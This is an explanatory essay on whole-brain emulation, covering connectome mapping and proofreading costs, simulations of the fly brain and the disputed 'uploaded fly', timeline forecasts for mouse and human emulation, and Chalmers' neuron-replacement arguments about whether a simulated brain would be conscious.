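Digital Brain is the smaller model, but there is better evidence that it resembles a brain. Its correlation of 0.53 during the picture task is modest, but this was a test it could have failed. *CerebroSim* has had no such test, and its programmers acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and functional MRI signals, which they hope better models of blood flow will resolve.

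CerebroSim also can't learn, because its programmers left out plasticity. They thought there was too little biological evidence to set the rules for it across a whole brain. The model has no body, no senses and no task, so there is no behavior to compare with a person's.

### The gross characteristics modeled so far

If "gross characteristics" means size and general layout, computers can already model them. Existing simulations have the right number of neurons, divided among the major regions in roughly the right proportions, and a number of synapses at the low end of estimates for a human brain. The simulated cortex has layers, and the connections between regions follow those in scans of living people. CerebroSim adds realistic delays, and the human-scale Fugaku model produces some of the rhythms of a resting brain.

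Scans can't measure most of the characteristics that these simulations still lack. No human-scale simulation has a real person's synapses or the full variety of cell types. Digital Brain and CerebroSim also lack neuromodulators and synapses that change with experience. Neither team reports a network that forms a memory, switches between waking and sleep, or controls a body.

More computing power would make these networks faster and could support more elaborate neurons. Wang and Aimone expect that adding learning and dendrites could eventually make neurons take more computation to simulate than synapses. But programmers would still have to choose the settings for those neurons, and for most of the human brain they would be guessing.

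## The biological data a faithful model needs

Markram told Lehrer that computers were holding his team back. Small animals offer a way to test that claim because their brains take little computing power to simulate. Zanichelli and colleagues put the computing power needed to simulate a mouse neuron at up to 4 million FLOP/s. At that rate, a model of all 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* needs about 1.2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of a personal computer in 2005. A single graphics processor can simulate the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain.

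Scientists have models that reproduce some of the worm's movements, such as zigzag crawling, but none that does everything a worm does. Much of what they lack is data about how its cells work and what those cells do in a living worm. Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, and computers should have been powerful enough to run a faithful model for about twenty years.

### Wiring, cell properties and activity

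A connectome shows which neurons connect to each other and through how many synapses. Researchers get it by imaging dead tissue.

Modelers also need to know the properties of cells and synapses, such as which chemicals a neuron releases, which ion channels it has and how strongly each synapse acts. The most precise method is the patch clamp. A researcher seals a fine glass pipette onto a neuron, injects current and measures the voltage. Doing this to two neurons at once lets the researcher stimulate one and measure the effect on the other. The method is slow and covers only a few cells at a time.

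Finally, modelers need recordings of neural activity from living animals to set the values they couldn't measure and to test the finished model. Electrodes pick up individual spikes, but only from nearby cells. In calcium imaging, researchers give an animal a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron. A microscope can then follow a huge number of neurons, but the glow changes too slowly to show each spike. Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond to the membrane's voltage. It is fast enough to show single spikes but so far works on fewer cells.

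### Making a wiring map

The thinnest axons, the output fibers of neurons, are about 50 nanometers wide. An ordinary light microscope blurs together anything closer than about 250 nanometers, so most connectomes come from electron microscopes. The process has five steps:

1. Fix. Researchers pump preserving chemicals through the brain as the animal dies. They then stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes visible.
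2. Slice. A machine cuts the tissue into sections, often 30 to 100 nanometers thick. Some microscopes instead photograph the top of a solid block, shave off a thin layer and photograph the new surface.
3. Image. The microscope scans each section with electrons. The fastest models scan with 91 beams at once.
4. Trace. Software lines up the images into a three-dimensional stack. AI programs then mark which points belong to the same cell and find the synapses.
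5. Proofread. People correct the software's mistakes. It may have broken one neuron into pieces, which is a split error, or joined two neurons together, which is a merge error.

Even a very low error rate causes trouble because each axon passes through so many imaged sections. An axon one millimeter long crosses 50,000 sections, each 20 nanometers thick. If the software had a one-in-10,000 chance of losing the axon at each section, it would trace the whole millimeter correctly less than 1 percent of the time.

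Electron microscopes also show very little about molecules. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) notes that receptors, ion channels and neuromodulators are largely invisible in wiring maps. Expansion microscopy may help fill this gap. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, which pulls the tissue's parts far enough apart for a light microscope to distinguish them. They can then attach glowing labels to particular proteins. In 2025, one group enlarged mouse cortex about 16-fold and traced its neurons at a resolution of around 20 nanometers, but the sample was only a thousandth of a cubic millimeter.

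### The maps that exist

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Tissue mapped | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 (whole body) | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | Complete |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Whole female brain; whole male brain and nerve cord | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Whole brain | Under way in September 2025 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, or 0.2 percent of the brain | About 1,700 of 120,000 neurons by January 2025 |
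| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex | 104 of about 16,000 neurons at release in 2024 |

The first worm connectome took more than a decade. Researchers traced neurons by hand on printed images and combined images from several animals into one diagram. By 2021, researchers could complete eight worm connectomes in two years, which Jain and Lichtman count as a forty-fold speedup.

The human sample came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy, and its exact volume is about 1.05 mm³. As a share of a 1,200 cm³ brain, that is:

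1.05 mm³ ÷ 1,200,000 mm³ = 0.000000875, or about 0.00009 percent

Zanichelli and colleagues put the sample at 0.00007 percent of a human brain in their text and 0.000001 percent in a table. The figure in the text fits a 1 mm³ sample of a large, 1,400 cm³ brain. The figure in the table is almost 90 times too small, perhaps because someone wrote one-millionth (0.000001) as a percentage without converting it. Jain and Lichtman also describe samples of this size as one-millionth of a human brain.

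Proofreaders had checked only 104 neurons, fewer than 1 percent of those in the sample, when its makers released it. A human brain has about 830 million times as many neurons as they had checked.

### Storage, microscopes and labor

Imaging a human brain in cubes 10 nanometers wide would mean recording 1.2 × 10^21 cubes. At two bytes per cube, the images would take up 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes). Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, depending on the size of the brain, and cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025. The existing human sample produced 1.4 petabytes of images, which scales up to about 1.6 zettabytes for a whole brain, so the 2.4-zettabyte estimate looks reasonable.

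Compression could make the images manageable to store. One method shrinks electron microscope images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, which would reduce 2.4 zettabytes to 19 exabytes. The largest data centers can hold several exabytes. Researchers could also delete most of the images once they trusted the map, since the human-scale CerebroSim model fits in 2.7 petabytes.

Microscope time is harder to reduce. A 91-beam microscope records about 200 million cubes per second after allowing for downtime:

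- Mouse brain: 5 × 10^17 cubes ÷ 200 million per second = about 80 microscope-years
- Human brain: 1.2 × 10^21 cubes ÷ 200 million per second = about 190,000 microscope-years

Twenty such microscopes could therefore image a mouse brain in four years. Imaging a human brain in the same time would take nearly 50,000 of them. Advanced electron microscopes cost between $500,000 and $10 million each.

Proofreading has been the most expensive step. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that it makes up more than 95 percent of a project's cost. They put the full cost of mapping a neuron at $16,500 for the original worm connectome, in 2025 dollars, and about $100 for recent zebrafish work. Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled. Correcting just the nearby axon branches of a pyramidal cell, a common type in the cortex, takes a proofreader about 40 hours, which costs $400 at $10 an hour.

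PATHFINDER, an AI system, could greatly reduce this cost. It generates many possible ways to join the fragments of a neuron, and a second model checks whether each resulting shape looks like a real neuron. In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues tested it on all the axons in a sample of mouse cortex. It made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method, and proofreaders could work up to 84 times faster than previous estimates for a whole mouse brain.

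A rough calculation shows how much that would matter for a human brain:

- Without PATHFINDER: 86 billion neurons × $400 = about $34 trillion
- With an 84-fold speedup: 86 billion neurons × $4.76 = about $410 billion

Both totals are probably too high in one respect, because most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that should be easier to check than pyramidal cells. But the $400 covers only local branches, while some human axons run from the cortex to the lower spine. The 84-fold figure is a best case for high-quality images of mouse tissue, and even if it held for humans, the project would still need the microscopes.

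Other groups have automated parts of proofreading. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained a program on people's corrections to a map of the male fly. They estimate that it could provide 90 percent of the benefit of one kind of proofreading for 20 percent of the cost. The program also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectomeBench2*, collected more than 700,000 decisions by expert proofreaders on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. A single AI model trained on them made such decisions as accurately as people do. *Probe-EM* (July 2026) introduced a tracing method that cuts manual proofreading time by a third.

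More computing power therefore helps with the shortage of data by replacing human labor. This partly supports Markram's premise, though he had a different use for the computers in mind.

### Recording a living brain

Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while detecting every spike. In the worm, researchers have recorded about half the neurons, at roughly two images per second. In larval zebrafish, which are transparent, they have recorded more than 70,000 of about 100,000 neurons, but only about once per second. One group used voltage imaging to record 25,000 to 33,000 zebrafish neurons at 200 images per second, and presented data from a single fish.

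The largest recording of brain activity in a mouse captured about a million neurons at two images per second. That is a little over 1 percent of the neurons in its brain, all near the surface. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can't pick out single cells more than about 1 to 1.5 millimeters down. In surgical patients, the record is only about 100 neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect mapping the wiring of a large brain to become feasible long before recording most of its cells, because researchers can spend years imaging a dead brain, but a living one keeps changing while they record it. Modelers of a mouse or human brain would therefore have to infer what many neurons do from their structure and molecules.

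### Why wiring doesn't settle behavior

Even with a complete wiring map, modelers have to assign a strength to every synapse and a set of electrical properties to every neuron. Many different choices can produce the same activity. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, and always fire together in the recordings. C's voltage rises by 10 millivolts each time, and C fires if the rise is at least 7. The three models below all match the recordings:

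| Model | Effect of A (mV) | Effect of B (mV) | A and B together (mV) | With B silenced (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | +5 | +10, C fires | +5, C stays silent |
| 2 | +8 | +2 | +10, C fires | +8, C fires |
| 3 | +14 | −4 | +10, C fires | +14, C fires |

Recording the same activity for another hour wouldn't help, because A and B would still fire together. A researcher has to silence B in a real animal and see what C does. A model that matches every available recording could still be wrong about what happens when B is silenced, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to study consciousness by silencing neurons in a model.

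Scientists can run such tests on living animals with optogenetics. They give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then switch the cells on or off with light. A fly brain has about 2 × 10^10 possible pairs of neurons, far too many to test. But only about 0.01 percent of the pairs share a synapse, so a wiring map could reduce the number to test to about two million. This works only if neurons without a direct connection have little direct effect on each other.

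Experiments on the worm give some reason to doubt this. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they don't touch. The worm may rely on such chemicals more than other animals do, but flies and mammals have them too.

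Modelers have tried to infer the missing data. The Blue Brain Project's most recent large model had 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses from rat cortex. Without a map of those synapses, its makers placed model neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the density matched real cortex. Frégnac objected that this produces a "possible" connectome, realistic only in a statistical sense. CerebroSim's wiring has the same weakness.

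Jain and Lichtman suggest training AI to infer missing properties, using tissue for which researchers have both a wiring map and recordings. Researchers already have both for the cubic millimeter of mouse cortex. Before slicing it, they recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. If an AI could learn to predict a cell's behavior from its shape and connections, modelers might not need to record every cell. Researchers would still have to show that the predictions hold in other parts of the brain and in other species, and they have little human data to check them against.

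### What a model of the fly brain can predict

The fruit fly is the best test of how faithful a model built from wiring alone can be. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of a female fly's brain with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In a model published the same year, Shiu and colleagues used this map to simulate most of the brain.

The researchers made the strength of each connection proportional to its number of synapses. They used an AI program's predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. The only number left to adjust was a factor that sets how strongly every synapse acts. They chose it so that making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times per second would make a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

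They then used the model to predict what would happen when they activated or silenced other neurons, and compared the predictions with experiments on real flies. According to a report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which Shiu co-authored, 91 percent of 164 predictions were correct. One prediction, that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibits feeding, was new and turned out to be right.

That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, since a model with the wrong synapse strengths might easily get the effects of silencing wrong. But the tests mostly concerned the relatively direct circuits for feeding and grooming. The model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a real fly's brain is always active, so the model has no equivalent of resting, waking or sleeping. It also can't learn.

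### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating. "We've uploaded a fruit fly," its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026).

Eon had connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. The two run in a loop:

1. The virtual fly touches sugar or gets dust on its antennae, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
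2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. The program reads a few neurons that normally carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's team picked these neurons by hand.
4. The program turns their activity into an instruction such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers in the body model carry it out, which changes what the fly senses.

Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the virtual fly from only the connections between neurons, their synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite or inhibit others, and integrate-and-fire neurons. The number appears to come from Shiu and colleagues' 164 predictions. If so, it measures how well the brain model predicted experiments before Eon gave it a body, not how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

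Andregg listed some limitations. FlyWire's map doesn't include the body, so Eon couldn't trace the neurons that control the muscles. The simulated fly also can't form long-term memories. Andregg still called it "a real uploaded animal" and said nobody knows what its experience is.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, rejected the word "upload" in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Its main objection is that the body model already had routines for walking and grooming, which the brain model only switched on and off. Almost any signal, even one from a random number generator, could produce lifelike movement in such a body. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment. A program with three rules (eat if there is sugar, groom if there is dust, otherwise walk) could probably have produced a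 similar video.

The video was also misleading because the flickering neurons shown beside the fly came mostly from a separate model of the fly's visual system, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, which had little influence on what the fly did. Eon called this activity "somewhat decorative" in a technical post after the announcement.

The Carboncopies Foundation argues that researchers should judge an emulation by whether its internal activity matches a real brain's. It asks, for example, whether Eon's digital fly has the internal compass that real flies use to track their heading, and whether it carries a particular fly's memories, neither of which Eon had shown.

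In the technical post, Eon defended its use of command neurons by comparing them to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let someone predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. It also said the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone can produce everything a fly does. Andregg later told The Verge that he thinks there are different levels of uploading.

Levels are a reasonable way to describe progress, but by that standard Shiu and colleagues had already partly uploaded a fly in 2024. Their model comes close to the "minimal brain emulation" of Zanichelli and colleagues. It has measured wiring, spiking point neurons and about 91 percent of the brain's neurons, though it gives them all the same basic electrical properties. Eon added a body and let the fly's actions affect what it senses next. This is useful engineering, but it provides no new evidence that the brain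 model works like a fly's brain.

*First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, September 2026) describes a map of 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, still connected through the neck. The map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor. The nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, contains the circuits that coordinate the legs. This newer map could make a better test possible, because modelers could try to make the simulated nervous system produce the steps itself, so that a wrong signal would make the fly stumble.

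The map also shows that small differences in wiring can have large effects. Male and female flies respond differently to the same sights and smells, yet fewer than 5 percent of the neurons in the male brain are unique to males or differ in form from those in the female brain. Because those neurons make so many connections, about 12 percent of the neurons in the male brain are wired differently.

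## Dates that count scanning and neuroscience as well

A fast enough computer can't emulate a brain until someone has scanned the brain and worked out how to turn the scan into a running program. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added both steps to the forecast. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs, which shows how much the answer varies. Each of his 100,000 runs had six steps:

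1. The program picks a level of detail, usually close to a model with ion channels and compartments. This sets the computing power needed.
2. It picks a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget of $1 to $10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
3. It takes a random sample of historical data on computing power per dollar and fits an S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off. Hardware is ready in the year when the budget buys enough computing power.
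4. It picks a year within the next 30 for serious research to begin, then adds the time needed to develop scanning, typically about ten years.
5. Starting from the same year, it adds the time neuroscientists need to learn how to interpret the scan. This time varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. The latest of the three dates is when the first emulation can arrive.

In an invented example, a run requires 10^22 FLOP/s and has a budget of $100 million. Computers then have to deliver 10^14 FLOP/s per dollar, which the hardware curve reaches in 2055. Research begins in 2026, with scanning ready after 14 years, in 2040, and neuroscience after 35 years, in 2061. Neuroscience is the limiting factor, so the emulation arrives in 2061.

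### Sandberg's results

Half of the successful runs produced an emulation before 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 percent came before 2040. Sandberg also tried a second set of hardware data, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and a version in which computing power grows exponentially without leveling off.

| | Main version | Nordhaus data | Exponential growth |
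|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of dates | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 | 2101 to 2129 |
| Chance before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% | not given |
| Runs in which hardware never gets good enough | 20% | 51% | none |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% | most runs |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% | few runs |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% | few runs |

The Nordhaus data give an earlier median even though fewer runs reach emulation. Computing power levels off sooner in that version, so the runs that succeed tend to be those that needed little of it. If failed runs are counted too, the chance of an emulation by the median date is 40 percent in the main version (half of 80 percent) and about 25 percent with the Nordhaus data.

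Which factor looks most important also depends on whether failed runs are counted. The shares in the last three rows must cover only successful runs, because hardware prevents success in 51 percent of the Nordhaus runs but is listed as arriving last in only 32 percent. If failed runs are counted as limited by hardware, hardware is the limiting factor in about two-thirds of all runs in both versions.

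Assuming unlimited growth gives the latest dates because the exponential curve follows the slow long-term trend in computing and misses the speedup after 2000. The choice of hardware curve alone moves the median date by more than 50 years.

### Which inputs are guesses

The hardware curve is the only input fitted to historical data. The level of detail comes from the informal 2007 workshop poll, and Sandberg chose the other ranges himself. He compared scanning to sequencing the human genome, which took about a decade. He had no comparison for neuroscience, because researchers won't know what kind of problem they face until they have solved much of it. He also assumed a solution exists. He advised readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt".

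Scanning should probably play a larger role than it does in the model. The model's budget covers only the computer, so the enormous cost of imaging a human brain never delays a simulation in the model. Sandberg also left out computer memory, which has tended to be the first resource that large brain simulations run short of.

The model is still useful for estimating how much warning there would be. If hardware arrives last, researchers will already have emulated small animals and will be waiting for bigger computers. If neuroscience arrives last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period of little visible progress, and there would already be enough computing power to run many copies of an emulation. Work on small animals currently looks more like the second case, since computers can easily run a worm-sized network but nobody has a faithful model of a worm.

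The model doesn't account for energy limits, which could cause a further delay. In most runs the first emulation uses far more power than a biological brain, and in some it uses more than the world's electricity production.

### Igarashi's projections

In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends*, Jun Igarashi (2025), who worked on the cerebellum simulation on the K computer, tried to replace some of the guesses with projections from trends in supercomputers, cell-type classification, connectomics and large-scale recordings of neural activity. He estimated that scientists could simulate a whole mouse brain at the cellular level around 2034 and the brain of a marmoset, a small monkey, around 2044. A human brain would probably come later.

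Igarashi apparently doesn't count a simulation as a whole human brain just because it has enough neurons. He wrote that nobody had simulated a whole human brain as of 2024, when Digital Brain already had 86 billion model neurons. CerebroSim has the same number, so it probably hasn't fulfilled his forecast at least 18 years early. He blamed a lack of both measurements and computing power, and three of his four trends concern measurements. CerebroSim's programmers showed that a computer can hold a network of that size, but they had no new data on human cell types or synapse-level wiring. Wang and Aimone asked whether the brain's size or its complexity would now be the bigger challenge, and CerebroSim is evidence only about size.

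The mouse date will be the first real test. Schons reports that a program the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. If the diagram took until 2033, modelers would have only a year to build a working simulation from it before Igarashi's date.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

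In May 2026, the Allen Institute reported that scientists could emulate the whole brain of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish in three to eight years, or between 2029 and 2034. It said a human emulation was likely a few decades away. The announcement presents the findings of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, which Schons led. His own essay also gives three to eight years, so the two count as one forecast. He based it on conversations with dozens of experts and on guesses informed by technological trends.

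Schons also gives optimistic dates for larger brains. He expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both depend on first succeeding with a small animal, which he thinks would cost about $100 million. But he says the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, so his range for a human emulation extends to the end of the century.

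The human budget assumes that costs will keep falling. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons scales up the expected cost of a mouse wiring diagram and estimates that the first human one would cost about $100 billion, not including the cost of building a model from it.

Neuroscientists as a group expect a much longer wait. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. They asked for the years by which respondents were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, mouse or human. The median answers were:

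| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human dates are less precise than they look because respondents had to choose the nearest year from a list that jumps from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. An answer of 2125 could mean any year from about 2110 to 2137.

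The survey also required an emulation to copy the original brain's internal causes so closely that nobody could distinguish its behavior from the original's. A human emulation would presumably need a particular person's memories and habits. But Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because modelers will have to combine data from many individuals.

A stricter definition doesn't fully explain the gap. The neuroscientists' median date for a worm with 300 neurons is more than ten years later than the date Schons expects for a fly with 140,000. Part of the reason may be that worms are unusually hard to record. According to Schons, a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its diameter every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current algorithm can track. People who work on emulation may also be more optimistic than other neuroscientists, or better informed about recent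 progress.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues received responses from only 7.3 percent of the general neuroscientists they reached and 12.1 percent of the memory specialists. The invitation didn't mention emulation, so enthusiasts and skeptics were less likely to be especially eager to take part. But hardly anyone can have relevant experience predicting an event a century away, so the dates given for human brain emulation are better evidence of widespread doubt than of when it will arrive.

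A public forecast falls between these views. *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) is a question on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. In late 2025, the combined estimate of 173 forecasters was November 2073. On a related question, Metaculus forecasters estimated that running the first emulation for an hour of its own experienced time would cost $7,620, with a range from $138 to $381,000.

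### Stanford's digital twin

Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute is trying to build a predictive brain model without waiting for a wiring diagram. Its Stanford Digital Brain Project, launched on November 2, 2026, will train an AI model on brain scans. The Transmitter reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors are paying for the project, and Stanford hasn't disclosed the amount.

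The team will combine two kinds of scan. A 7-tesla functional MRI scanner can locate activity to within about a millimeter, but it can't follow rapid changes. A helmet of magnetic sensors detects the tiny fields that active neurons produce, with millisecond timing but less certainty about where the signals come from. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned research campaigns, each adding a new area of mental function. In the first, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced.

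The project aims to predict how a brain will respond to a sight or sound, a task, a disease or a treatment. Chan (2026) reports in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that the researchers also want to predict the effects of disrupting brain activity. One of them, Daniel Yamins, gave the example of finding where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. In November 2026 the team was still awaiting ethics approval to recruit participants.

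The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute plans to test the model on conditions left out of its training, on other groups' data and against simpler models. It also proposes that a model required to match both kinds of scan, along with people's behavior, will show brain activity in finer detail than either scan does, perhaps rivaling electrodes inside the brain. This is a bold hypothesis because a cubic millimeter of cortex contains thousands of neurons, and a huge number of firing patterns could produce the same scan. To check whether the model's pattern was the right one, the team would need recordings from inside the brain, such as those from surgical patients.

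The term "digital twin" overstates what this model will be. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) describes a twin as a copy of a single brain that can still learn and adapt like the original, whereas Stanford will pool data from about 100 people. The model also won't contain a counterpart for each neuron, so it will be a simulation rather than an emulation, however accurate its predictions are. Accurate predictions don't necessarily explain anything, and The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will help them understand how brains work.

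### How AI research could change the dates

AI has already helped to shorten the projected time for mapping a mouse brain's wiring. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that the work would take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200 to $300 million and human proofreading $7 to $21 billion. In 2026 Schons thought that about five years and $100 million might be enough, though the same essay also gives a cost in the low hundreds of millions for the first map. He credits the AI tracing system PATHFINDER and two laboratory techniques, expansion microscopy and protein labels that give each neuron its own color code.

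AI helps less with the imaging in the Wellcome schedule, which takes about five years of continuous work on 20 electron microscopes. If AI had done everything else instantly, it would have saved only about 12 of the project's 17 years. Forty microscopes would halve the imaging time, but someone would have to build and pay for them.

AI would probably have the least effect on three kinds of work:

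- Preparing tissue. Technicians have to preserve, stain and slice or expand every piece of brain, and chemistry determines how long much of this takes. Robots could process more pieces at once without making each one faster.
- Building and running microscopes. AI could help design better ones, but each still needs time to scan a physical sample.
- Recording living brains. An experiment on how a memory changes over a month takes a month. Stanford's 14,000 hours of scans would occupy one machine for seven years if it ran eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

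Of these, recording neural activity is furthest from what an emulation might need. Schons estimates that recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion measurements per second. The best methods have gone from about a thousand measurements per second in the 1980s to about a million today. At that pace, reaching 17.2 trillion would take almost another century. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate a faster improvement, about a hundredfold since 2008, but at that rate it would still take about 60 years. Neither projection accounts for the difficulty of getting light or electrodes deep into a living person's brain.

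AI could probably save the most by inferring what neurons do from their structure and molecules, which would make most of those recordings unnecessary. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored, and suggests that studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data it needs. The surveyed neuroscientists thought recordings would still matter. Their median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain could in theory be emulated was 40 percent with only general data on the species, and 62 percent with recordings from that brain's own cells.

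Speeding up one step helps only until another becomes the limit. In the invented Monte Carlo run, neuroscience took 35 years and delayed the emulation until 2061. If AI cut those 35 years to five, the emulation would arrive in 2055, when the hardware was ready. Faster progress in chips could bring the date forward again, but to no earlier than 2040 unless scanning also improved. Schons similarly argues against expecting AI's gains to multiply, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps. Scientists might also discover that they need to measure hundreds of kinds of molecules instead of a few.

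Forecasts from 2014 or even 2024 may underestimate how much AI will speed up progress. Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, looked back at a 2014 book of predictions about neuroscience and concluded that people are "very bad at predicting exponential technology". Forecasters on Metaculus give only a 1 percent chance that emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence, so they expect human-level AI to come first and be available to help build an emulation. That is a good reason to expect wiring diagrams sooner than older estimates implied, but a weaker reason to bring forward the date of a human emulation by the same amount, because researchers would first have to show that their methods work on a fly and then on a mouse.

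### What each date refers to

| Source | Date | What would exist by then |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | 2064 (median, if it ever happens) | An emulation of a human brain running in real time |
| Igarashi | Mouse about 2034, marmoset about 2044, human later than 2044 | A simulation of the whole brain at the cellular level |
| Allen Institute | Fly and larval zebrafish 2029 to 2034, human a few decades away | An emulation that behaves as the brain does for the same internal reasons |
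| Schons | Mouse in the 2030s, human by the late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | A convincing emulation of a generic brain, without one individual's memories |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Worm 2045, mouse 2065, human 2125 (medians) | An emulation whose behavior nobody could distinguish from the original's |
| Metaculus | November 2073 | A human brain "successfully emulated in full" |
| The Transmitter, on Stanford's project | About 2031 | 14,000 hours of brain scans for training a predictive model, with no date for the finished model |

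## Whether a simulated brain would be conscious

An emulation that matched a person's brain spike for spike would talk about its experiences exactly as that person does, but philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether it would have experiences at all. Some think the right pattern of activity is enough for phenomenal consciousness. Others think consciousness also depends on the physical wiring of the machine, or on living tissue.

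### Replacing neurons one at a time

According to functionalism, a mental state depends only on its causal role, meaning what brings it about and what it leads to, and not on the material that plays the role. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a version of this view for experience, arguing that any system with the same functional organization as a conscious brain has the same experiences. A functional organization is a set of parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. It has to be described in enough detail to determine how the whole system behaves. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description of the brain is probably detailed enough.

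His argument starts by supposing the opposite:

1. Suppose a silicon copy of someone's brain has the same functional organization but no experience.
2. Surgeons could gradually turn the person into the copy by replacing each neuron with a chip that responds exactly as the neuron did.
3. Along the way, the person's experience would have to either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law has a jump like that.
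5. If it faded, someone halfway through would see pale pink and sincerely insist it was bright red, despite being rational and attentive.
6. Both outcomes are implausible, so the copy is probably conscious.

This argument leaves open whether the copy's experiences are the same as the person's. Chalmers adds a second thought experiment, which he calls "dancing qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). In it, the copy sees blue where the person sees red. If surgeons replace the brain a tenth at a time, at least one of the ten steps must change the color noticeably. They could install the silicon version of that tenth as a backup, with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple alternate between red and blue, but the person would never notice or mention it, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals either way. Chalmers finds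 this even harder to believe than fading.

A brain simulation has no chips standing in for individual neurons, so Chalmers extends his argument to cover it. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people who follow the same rules. The people gradually take over each other's tasks, until one of them does all the work and keeps written records of every neuron's state. He argues that the experience should remain if the records preserve the causal organization. A program that updates billions of model neurons from stored numbers is much like that last worker. The program may run much more slowly than a brain. Chalmers concedes that his switching argument can't fully rule out an effect of speed on experience, but he sees no reason to expect one.

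### Objections to the replacement argument

Several critics reject the claim that a person couldn't be so wrong about their own experience. The philosopher Ned Block points out that a person's experience can change without them experiencing a change. People often miss large changes in a scene they are looking at. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that if the replacement part sends the front of the brain exactly the same signals as the original did, it isn't absurd that the person would fail to notice a difference through introspection.

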